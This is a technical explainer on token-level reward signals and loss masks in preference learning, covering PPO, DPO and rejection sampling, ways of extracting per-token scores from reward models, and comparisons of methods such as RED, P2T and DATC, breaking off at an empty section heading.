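# Token-level reward signals for segmenting and masking text in preference learning

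## How preference learning scores an answer, and what a mask changes

Preference learning is the stage of training in which a language model learns which of several possible answers people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue ordinary text, and usually supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside two other kinds of late training: instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference learning covers qualities that are hard for a program to check, such as tone or whether an explanation helped the person who asked for it.

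In preference learning, a person, or a model standing in for one, usually compares two whole answers and picks one. Training then has to turn that one choice into changes in the probabilities of hundreds of words.

### Tokens, models and scores

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt *x* and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Sampling one, appending it and repeating the step produces an answer *y*. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

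$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the policy (the model being trained), θ is its set of parameters, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the sequence of tokens before position *t*. A method that raises or lowers an answer's log-probability does so through this sum, which has one term per token, and a mask removes some of those terms.

The process uses two more models. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from just before preference learning began, and is used to measure how far the policy has moved. The reward model scores the answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers built a reward model by removing the last layer of a fine-tuned language model and training the rest to output a single number. Labellers ranked four to nine answers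 to each prompt, and every pair in a ranking became a comparison.

The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, links the scores *r* to the labellers' choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>r</sub>)), where *y*<sub>c</sub> is the chosen answer and *y*<sub>r</sub> the rejected one.

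The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score wouldn't change any prediction. A score of −1 is therefore not bad in itself, and somebody has to decide where zero lies. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. In the usual design, as Lambert explains, the model outputs the score at the end-of-sequence token, after reading the whole text, and the comparison loss doesn't directly constrain what the same model would output halfway through.

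The scores are noisy even for whole answers. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose choices were not in the training data with 69.6% accuracy. Any token score extracted from such a model also contains this noise.

### Three ways to train on preferences

**Reinforcement learning with PPO.** In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The best-known algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. The objective is

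$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets its weight. The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In practice it applies at every token, while the reward comes only once, at the end-of-text token. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists this choice among the tricks that keep PPO stable. PPO also trains a value function, another model that estimates from each point in the answer how well the answer will turn out. It uses these estimates to calculate each token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), popular for training on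 reasoning, drops the value function. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in that answer.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. They began with the same KL-penalised objective, whose best policy has a known form: the reference model's probability times exp(*r*/β), rescaled to sum to one. Solved for the reward, that equation gives β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels and leaves a loss on the policy itself:

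$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each answer's β log ratio is its implicit reward, and the margin is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. A training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The same weight scales both changes, and it is larger when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward.

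**Rejection sampling fine-tuning.** This is the simplest of the three. As Lambert describes it, the trainer samples *N* answers per prompt, scores them with a reward model, keeps the best, and fine-tunes the model on those with the ordinary supervised loss. *B-STaR* (2024) gives the objective with an indicator that equals 1 for an answer worth keeping and 0 for any other:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

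Discarded answers contribute nothing, so the method never directly lowers the probability of any text. Meta's team used only this method in the earlier rounds of preference training for *Llama 2* (2023), then ran PPO on the result. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), whose masking method covers all three kinds of training, adds a KL penalty that the ordinary objective lacks.

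DPO and PPO differ more in the compute they need than in their results. DPO works from a fixed dataset and needs much less. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model both ways on five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The small average gap between two entire algorithms is useful context when a masking method reports a gain of a point or so.

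### The credit assignment problem

Take an invented answer to a question about bees: "Bees pollinate plants and are feathered birds that bark." The first half is true and the second is nonsense. Suppose the answer scores badly, with an advantage *A* of −1. The simplest policy-gradient update, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for language models, multiplies the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability by that one number:

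$$\Delta\theta \propto A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

As Lambert points out in his chapter on reinforcement learning, a positive *A* makes a token more likely and a negative *A* makes it less likely. With *A* = −1, the update lowers the probability of "pollinate" after "Bees", just as it lowers the probability of "bark" after "that". If the competing answers were even worse, such as "Bees are a brand of cement", the same sentence would score higher than they did, *A* would be positive, and training would make the wording about feathered birds that bark more likely.

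DPO raises the probability of everything in the chosen answer and lowers the probability of everything in the rejected one, so a single step can both reinforce errors in the good answer and penalize correct text in the bad one. Rejection sampling can only reinforce errors, by copying them along with the rest of a good answer. Deciding which parts of an answer deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. Li and colleagues give the examples of a correctly quoted proverb in a bad answer and a small inaccuracy in a good one, which they think can contribute to hallucination.

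Giving every token in an answer the same advantage is defensible because the errors should partly cancel over many samples. "Pollinate" also appears in good answers about bees, so training will sometimes raise its probability and sometimes lower it, while words typical of bad answers should be lowered most. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment (Zhang, 2026), calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works on shorter answers. PPO's value function can in principle do better by detecting where the sentence about bees goes wrong, though Zhang adds that the quality of these token-level estimates is still disputed. Using one advantage for every token is harder to defend when answers are long. Answers in early RLHF ran to about 500 tokens, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and still gets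 one reward at the end. The survey counts 56 methods for dividing credit published between January 2024 and July 2026.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence of harm in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight answers to each of a set of mathematics questions and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they started from the original weights, made one GRPO update, and measured the change in log-probability of the correct answers. The log-probability should rise, but on many questions it hardly did, and on some it fell. When they set the negative advantages to zero, so that only correct answers trained the model, the gains on many of those questions were several times larger. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or right but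 in the wrong format.

Removing the penalties for wrong answers entirely lowered the average score by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO in a test on Qwen-Math-1.5B. Wrong answers contain useful information, but penalising every token in them equally is a problem. The experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters on mathematics, so the size of the effect in a large chat model is unknown.

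*GAW-PO* (2026) applies a similar idea to pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For each token in the rejected answer, the method computes the direction of parameter change that would make the token more likely, and compares it with the corresponding direction for the chosen answer. When the two directions are close, the method penalizes the token less, because suppressing it would undo some of what the model learns from the chosen answer.

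### What a loss mask does

A loss mask is a list of weights, one per token and usually 0 or 1, that decides which tokens count directly in the training objective. For the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with *m*<sub>t</sub> as the weight of token *t*, the masked version is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} m_t \, \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token with weight 0 adds nothing to the loss, so no gradient starts from its position.

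Masks of this kind are routine in supervised fine-tuning, where developers usually mask the prompt so that the model learns to write answers and not to imitate users. Sebastian Raschka gives an example with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 answer tokens, in which about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss come from the prompt. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) masked everything except the last turn of a conversation. Masks in preference learning also exclude parts of the answer itself.

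Suppose rejection sampling has kept the bee sentence because no candidate was better. If each word counts as one token, a mask might put 1 on each word of "Bees pollinate plants" and 0 on the other six words, leaving three terms in the loss. Training code often averages over the unmasked tokens, so each of the three gets a weight of one third instead of the one ninth it would get without the mask. A mask can therefore strengthen the training signal on the tokens it keeps, unless the code divides by the full length.

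A loss mask is easy to confuse with an attention mask, which stops a model from seeing certain tokens. A loss mask excludes tokens from the loss but leaves them in the input. As Raschka stresses, later tokens still attend to the masked ones, and the model still uses computation to process them. A masked error therefore remains part of the context for the text that follows it. If the bee answer went on "They live in hives" and the mask kept that sentence, the policy would be trained to write a true sentence after calling bees barking birds.

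A mask removes the direct push on a token's probability, but training can still change that probability indirectly. Every prediction uses the same parameters, and the gradient from a kept token also runs back through the internal states that the model computed for earlier, masked tokens. An update on "plants" can therefore raise or lower the probability of "feathered". Deng and colleagues measured a spillover of this kind when penalties on wrong answers held back the right ones.

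### Masks and dense rewards

A mask determines which tokens count, while a dense reward determines how much each one counts and sometimes in which direction. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dense weighting method, DATC, which multiplies GRPO's advantage for the answer by a weight at each token. The weight is based on an estimate, from the reward model's gradients, of how much the update at that token would raise the reward. All the weights are positive and they average 1. If the bee sentence has an advantage of −1, "pollinate" might get a weight of 0.4 and "bark" 1.6. The update still pushes down the probability of both words, but four times as hard for "bark". A 0/1 mask would remove "pollinate" from the update.

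DATC beat plain GRPO in all four settings its developers tested, with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. A method can therefore improve results while still making good tokens slightly less likely.

The choice between the two depends on how much one trusts the size of a token score. A threshold mask uses only whether a score falls above or below the threshold, not how far. Li and colleagues report that token-level rewards often have a variance 10 to 100 times that of whole-answer signals, which gives them a reason to discard the size. The drawback is that a token scoring just above the threshold counts in full, while one scoring just below it doesn't count at all.

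Finer units are not automatically better in either case. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that most work in the area has pursued denser token-level signals without establishing what size of unit a reward can meaningfully apply to. In the bee sentence, for example, the word "are" is neither true nor false, but the phrase "are feathered birds that bark" is false.

The work runs in a fixed order. Researchers first get a score for each token from a reward model, the policy's own probabilities or human labels. They then use the scores to group tokens into spans, runs of consecutive tokens that training treats as one unit. A rule turns the spans into a mask for PPO, DPO or rejection sampling. Li and colleagues' rule, for example, keeps high-scoring tokens in preferred answers and low-scoring tokens in dispreferred ones. Finally, researchers test whether the mask helped. Any mask makes the model train on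 fewer tokens, which can change the results by itself, so the test needs a control that drops tokens at random, like the one Deng and colleagues used for their selective penalty.

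## Reading token scores from a model trained on whole answers

A preference dataset records which of two answers somebody preferred, but nothing about the individual words in them. One way to get token scores is to pay for token-level labels and train a scorer on them. It is cheaper to extract scores from a model that already exists for another purpose, whether the reward model, PPO's value function, or a policy trained with DPO. It is easy to get a number for every token this way but harder to show that the number is meaningful, because most of these models were trained only on whole answers.

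### Prefix scores and their differences

A reward model usually processes text from left to right, so its internal state at any position depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to that point. The final layer that scores the whole answer at its last token also works on the earlier states, so the same forward pass gives a prefix score at every position for free. Write *s*<sub>t</sub> for the prefix score after token *t*, and *s*<sub>0</sub> for the score of the prompt with no answer. The change at token *t* is then

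$$d_t = s_t - s_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t = s_T - s_0$$

The changes sum to the final score minus the starting score because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Here are some invented prefix scores for the bee sentence, starting from 0:

| | Bees | pollinate | plants | and | are | feathered | birds | that | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
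| Prefix score | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| Change | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 | 0 | −1.1 |

The changes add up to the answer's score, −2.0. If the answer continues with "They live in hives" and the score rises from −2.0 to −1.2, the new sentence is bad by level, because the score is still below the dividing line of zero, but good by change, because the score rose. The word "and" is good by level and neutral by change. The level reflects the whole answer so far, including any earlier mistakes, so someone who wants to punish only the mistake needs the change, which measures what one token added.

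Levels also depend on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Adding 5 to every score would make all the scores in the bee sentence positive but leave the changes the same. However, changes vary more from one token to the next. Li and colleagues at Alibaba use both changes and levels. They mark a segment boundary where the score changes a lot from the previous token, then compare the reward with a baseline to set the mask.

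*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the changes directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. PPO normally gives a single reward at the last token, but RED gives each token its own *d*<sub>t</sub>, or a weighted mix of *d*<sub>t</sub> and the usual reward. In the paper's example, a question asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The reward model gives a correct answer 0.8, and RED assigns most of the credit to the opening "Yes". RED improved on the same algorithms with a single final reward in tests on question answering, summarisation and harmlessness, using base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

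RED is also guaranteed to keep the same best answer as the old reward, because its rewards for an answer add up to *s*<sub>T</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>, and *s*<sub>0</sub> depends only on the prompt. This is a case of potential-based shaping, the established reinforcement learning result that adding the change in some function of the state to each step's reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The result holds for any function, including one that returns random numbers, so it isn't evidence that prefix scores are informative. It also stops applying once a mask drops some of the tokens, because the remaining changes no longer add up to the answer's score.

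### Temporal-difference errors

The temporal-difference error measures how far one token moved the prediction of PPO's value function *V*:

$$\delta_t = \rho_t + \gamma V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

Here ρ<sub>t</sub> is the reward paid at token *t*, and γ is a discount on later rewards, often set to 1. If "feathered" takes the prediction from 1.4 to −0.2 and earns no reward itself, its error is −1.6. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, PPO combines these errors into advantages by a method called generalised advantage estimation:

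$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count toward a token's advantage. At λ = 0, the advantage is the token's own error, δ<sub>t</sub>. At λ = 1, with γ also 1, it equals the total reward from that point on minus the prediction just before the token. In the bee sentence, "pollinate" would then get a negative advantage because the answer ended badly. δ<sub>t</sub> or a small λ is therefore better for finding which token made the answer go wrong.

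PPO already trains a value function, so computing temporal-difference errors requires no extra model, but DPO and GRPO have no value function. The errors are also inaccurate at the start of training. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that a value function initialised from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Li and colleagues at Alibaba allow their mask to use either reward-model scores computed in advance or temporal-difference errors computed during training.

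### The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model

Because log-probabilities add, the implicit reward of a whole answer under DPO splits into one score per token:

$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Computing the token scores takes one forward pass through each model. If β is 0.1 and training doubled a token's probability from 10% to 20%, the token's score is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. If training halved the probability, the score is about −0.07. SePO, TIS-DPO and T-REG, three variants of DPO, use scores of this kind to select or weight tokens.

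The score measures how far training moved a token's probability, which is only loosely related to how good the token is. Correct but predictable words score close to zero because their probability has almost no room to rise. For example, if the reference model already gave a correct token 99%, that token can't score above 0.001 at this β.

*From r to Q* (2024) argues that the log-ratio can be read as an advantage, and gives an example where this reading works. The researchers altered a text to include a higher-level job and a matching higher salary, then coloured each token by its implicit reward. The DPO-trained model's scores picked out the false statements and stayed about the same elsewhere. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) coloured the tokens of another pair of answers in the same way and found plain DPO's scores imprecise.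 Each paper's illustration is a single case, so the two show that the score can work and can fail, but not how often.

Measurements over a whole training run provide more evidence. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked implicit rewards throughout DPO and found that the tokens with the largest rewards kept changing. They also tracked the token weights that their method computes from these rewards. Of the tokens with weights in the top fifth early in training, only 33.6% were in the top fifth at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Earlier researchers had noticed large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to reading the rewards too early in training.

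They found a second source of noise in the reference model. When the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens, a small change in the policy moves the log-ratio a lot. The reference model's uncertainty at a position had a correlation of 0.86 with how much the score there varied between checkpoints. A large implicit reward may therefore mark an important word or just a position where many words would have fit.

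### Sharing out a score by attention or influence

The remaining methods divide the answer's final reward among its tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does this with attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes to the reward model's state at the last position. If "bark" has 30% of the attention, it gets 30% of the final reward. This needs no extra training or forward pass.

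Attention weights are never negative, however, so every token's share has the same sign as the answer's score. In a bad answer, "pollinate" gets a smaller penalty than "bark", but never a reward. A rule for finding good tokens in bad answers therefore can't use the sign of such a score. Attention shares also gave worse results than PPO with its ordinary single reward in the RED experiments on question answering.

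Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a more direct question: how much would the score change if this token were blank? In the version they updated in October 2026, a token's influence is

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \;\approx\; \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^{\top} (e_i - e_{\varnothing})$$

*E* is the list of vectors the reward model uses to represent the tokens, *e*<sub>i</sub> is the vector for token *i*, and *e*<sub>∅</sub> is the vector for a blank. The exact version requires a separate run of the reward model for every token. The approximation on the right uses the gradient, which measures how the reward changes with each vector, so one forward and one backward pass cover all the tokens.

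The method, called P2T, works with a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. It keeps the step's reward *R*<sub>s</sub> for every token and adds a share in proportion to the size of the token's influence:

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

The absolute value bars discard the sign, so an influential token gets extra reward in a good step and extra penalty in a bad one, whether it pushed the score up or down. Wu and colleagues also tried a signed version, which rewards tokens that raised the step's score and penalises those that lowered it. On seven mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on final answers alone gave an average score of 48.0. Adding plain step rewards raised the average to 50.6, while the signed version reached 52.6 and the unsigned version 53.8.

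This result complicates masking, which depends on whether a token helped or hurt. The signed version still beat plain step rewards by two points, but it scored 1.2 points lower than the version that ignored the sign. Wu and colleagues suspect that positive and negative shares within a step don't balance, which would distort the total reward, and they leave a better use of the sign to later work. A 0/1 mask doesn't add the shares into a reward, so it may avoid this problem, but the study didn't test one.

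The choice of blank also matters, because an influence score is always a comparison with some alternative, and a poor alternative can eliminate the gain. The padding token, which almost never appears inside an answer, gave the 53.8. An all-zero vector gave 51.4, and the token that closes a turn of conversation gave 50.3, slightly less than plain step rewards.

| Token score | What it needs | Extra work per answer | Can tokens in one answer get opposite signs? |
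|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score | A reward model | None | Yes, around a chosen baseline |
| Change in prefix score | A reward model | One subtraction per token | Yes |
| Temporal-difference error | A value function | None during PPO | Yes |
| Implicit reward | A DPO-trained policy and its reference model | One forward pass through each | Yes |
| Attention share | A reward model's attention weights | None | No |
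| Gradient influence | A reward model and a choice of blank | One backward pass | Yes, if the sign is kept |

### The partial-answer objection

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on full answers may give a partial answer any score. The Bradley-Terry loss contains only the scores of the two complete answers, so changing a partial answer's score doesn't change the loss. In the paper's extreme case, the model outputs zero at every position except the last, where it outputs the correct score, and its training loss is perfect. The paper studies using a reward model's scores for partial answers to steer a frozen language model as it writes, but the objection applies equally to masks.

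A three-token example makes this concrete. The chosen answer is "Bees make honey", with a score of 2, and the rejected one is "Bees make cement", with a score of −1. Below are the changes in prefix score from three imaginary reward models that all start from 0:

| | Bees | make | honey (chosen) | cement (rejected) | Chosen total | Rejected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −1 |
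| Model B | 0 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Model C | +3 | −4 | +3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

All three models predict a 95% chance that people prefer the first answer and have a loss of 0.049 on this pair, so no comparison of whole answers can distinguish them. But a mask that dropped negative tokens from the chosen answer would remove "make" under model C and nothing under the other two. Model C also doesn't give "cement" a negative score. Adding any amount to a prefix score raises one token's change and lowers the next one's by the same amount, so any number of such models can be built. RED's token rewards are therefore undetermined, because of the same algebra that makes them safe for training.

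Token scores from DPO's implicit reward are somewhat better determined. The policy's probabilities must sum to one at every position, so if the data fixed the probability of every possible answer, the token scores would be fixed too. But real datasets compare only a handful of answers per prompt, so the training objective constrains the total score and leaves its division among tokens mostly open. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) therefore calls this division "weakly identified".

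The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network might still give sensible scores halfway through an answer. Nikulkov tested this by comparing the scores at the midpoint of both answers in a pair. Across seven ordinary reward models, the better answer had the higher midpoint score between 48.0% and 60.1% of the time, and most of the models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. At the last token, the same models scored the better answer higher 84% to 94% of the time.

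*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found a more encouraging result. On 50 prompts, the score of an answer's first block had a correlation of 0.51 with the final score, rising to 0.97 by the third block. Part of the rise is automatic, because by the third block the partial answer is most of the full one. The correlations also include differences in score between prompts that are unrelated to the answers. Nikulkov's test compares two answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what token scores have to do.

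### Training every prefix

The most direct fix is to train the reward model on partial answers too. Rashid and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry loss at every length, comparing the first *i* tokens of the chosen answer with the first *i* tokens of the rejected one. They assume that the beginning of a chosen answer is preferable to the beginning of a rejected one, but acknowledge that people find unfinished texts hard to compare. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* similarly trains the implicit reward's score at every prefix to predict whether the finished answer was right.

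Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling, starts from a definition of what a prefix score should mean: the expected final score, given the answer so far. It adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \big(s_{t-1} - \mathrm{sg}[s_t]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{look}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(s_t - \mathrm{sg}[s_T]\big)^2$$

The smoothness loss pulls each prefix score towards the next one, and the lookahead loss pulls it towards the final one. The marker sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the later score as a fixed target and moves only the earlier one. Nikulkov applies both terms to the chosen and rejected answers, with weights of 0.1 and 0.01, and leaves the architecture and data unchanged.

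Why should the result be an expected reward? Take the lookahead loss first. At a given prefix the model must output one number *f*, although the final score *Z* depends on how the answer continues. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z - f)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Z) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Z] - f\big)^2$$

The first part doesn't depend on *f*, and the second is zero only when *f* equals the mean of *Z*. In the bee example, if "honey" and "cement" follow "Bees make" equally often, the best output after "make" is 0.5, halfway between 2 and −1. "Honey" then adds 1.5 and "cement" subtracts 1.5. Model A behaves this way, and models B and C now incur a penalty.

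The smoothness loss also leads each score to the mean final score, but does so one step at a time. The best score just before the last token is the mean of the final scores that might follow. The best score one token earlier is the mean of those means, which is again the mean final score, and so on back to the start. The stop-gradient is necessary because without it each score would also be pulled towards the one before, and would settle midway between the previous score and the expected next one. The two losses have the same form as the two standard ways of training a value function, which is where the paper's title comes from.

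The table gives the share of pairs in which each kind of model scored the better answer higher, at the last token and at the midpoint. Nikulkov trained the implicit-reward model on the same data with a DPO-style objective.

| Base model | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward | Temporally coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% / 52.3% | 79.8% / 75.3% | 86.5% / 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% / 52.0% | 83.0% / 77.8% | 90.4% / 74.3% |
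| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% / 51.1% | 84.4% / 79.8% | 92.5% / 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% / 60.1% | 82.6% / 78.3% | 93.6% / 88.9% |

The method greatly improves midpoint scores in the larger models without harming the final ones. It helps much less in small models, where the implicit reward is better for scoring half an answer. Most of the gain seems to come from the lookahead loss. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the lookahead loss alone brought midpoint accuracy to 77.9%, while the smoothness loss alone, at its chosen weight, brought it to 61.1%.

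The scores can also locate errors. When an answer listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the coherent model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct ones that followed. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a coherent model trained on mathematics scored 44.9, against 43.2 for the best implicit-reward model and 24.7 for attention shares. A coherent model trained on general preference data scored only 23.7. The best model trained on step-by-step labels reached 78.3, so token scores extracted from whole-answer judgements are still far behind direct supervision, at least in mathematics.

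Nikulkov also found that the prefix scores only approximate expected rewards. Early on, they are too low for chosen answers and too high for rejected ones. The error shrinks as the answer goes on but never reaches zero, because the score often jumps sharply at the end-of-text token. Until that token appears, the answer could still continue and improve or get worse. When the scores are used to build a mask, part of the credit for an answer therefore falls on a token with no content.

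Using one frozen coherent model as both reward model and value function in PPO cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. Nikulkov also compared answers from an ordinary PPO policy with answers from one that used a lightly adapted coherent model as its value function. An AI judge preferred the coherent version 33.7% of the time and the ordinary one 34.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nikulkov didn't use the scores as a mask or as token rewards in this experiment.

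Expected reward can rank the opening of the best answer below the opening of a worse one. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) show this with a small example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Suppose one opening leads half the time to the best possible answer, worth 6, and half the time to a terrible one, worth −6. Another opening always leads to an answer worth 4. The expected scores are 0 and 4, so the first opening ranks lower. The researchers also prove that training on prefix comparisons, the fix they proposed in an earlier paper, can go wrong in the same way if most continuations of a good opening in the data are bad.

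Their alternative is to score a prefix by its best possible continuation, which would give 6 and 4. This suits a program that is choosing its next word and can keep choosing well, but it suits span labelling less well. The best outcome reachable after a token was already reachable before it, so a token can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Changes in the score would therefore show only where the text got worse. Expected reward can also show where it got better, but it depends on which continuations are typical.

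### Disagreement between reward models

Even a reward model with sound prefix scores represents only one view of what people prefer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, measured how much these views differ. They gave ten highly ranked open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Each token was a complete answer, so the partial-answer objection doesn't apply.

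The rankings correlated positively for every pair of models, but the strength of the correlation varied widely. Even two models from the same developer differed greatly. One ranked words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-ranked tokens were fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, which Christian and colleagues trace to training data where those words appear mostly in rejected answers. A mask built on such scores could treat the mere mention of a group as a fault.

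Some of the variation comes from the language model each reward model was built on. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the question about the "greatest" thing, this held in eight of the ten models, and in five after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the word was. One-word answers are unusual for these models, and the study didn't measure how scores change within long answers. Still, the results are a reason to check any set of token labels against a second reward model.

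P2T's results support this. Replacing its process reward model with either of two others lowered the average from 53.8 to 52.4 or 50.0, so the choice of reward model mattered almost as much as the decision to use token scores at all. Li and colleagues at Alibaba add that token scores depend on how well the reward model matches the policy, and that a slight difference in style between the two can make the scores vary wildly.

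### The scores compared in training

In October 2026 Hu and colleagues compared their DATC weighting method with RED, P2T and plain GRPO. Every run started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model after light supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, DATC won 49.6% of the time, plain GRPO 37.4%, P2T 36.4% and RED 13.2%. DATC also scored highest on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts from real users, with 39.3%, compared with 29.7% for P2T, 28.5% for GRPO and 22.3% for RED.

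RED's collapse contradicts its own developers' results. The partial-answer objection may explain this, since RED relies on the prefix scores of an ordinary reward model. The algorithm may also be responsible. GRPO has no value function to smooth out noisy token rewards, and Li and colleagues had already seen smaller gains from RED with an algorithm that lacks one. P2T was designed for process reward models and reasoning, whereas this test used general instructions. The developers of the winning method ran the comparison, which covers only one model.

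Like P2T, DATC uses the reward model's gradient, but it compares each token with the other tokens the policy might have written at that point, while P2T compares it with a blank. DATC also keeps the score's sign, so a token that raises the reward gets more weight in a good answer and less in a bad one. When Hu and colleagues removed the directional part and kept only the sizes, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 1.5%. P2T did better without the sign, so whether the sign is worth using seems to depend on what the score compares the token with.

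The most useful test for anyone building a mask is the shuffled control, which randomly reassigned DATC's weights among the tokens of each answer. The weights were as uneven as before but no longer matched the words. The win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below plain GRPO. Uneven weights alone did harm, and the gain came from putting them on the right tokens.

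## Collecting token labels to train a scorer or check one

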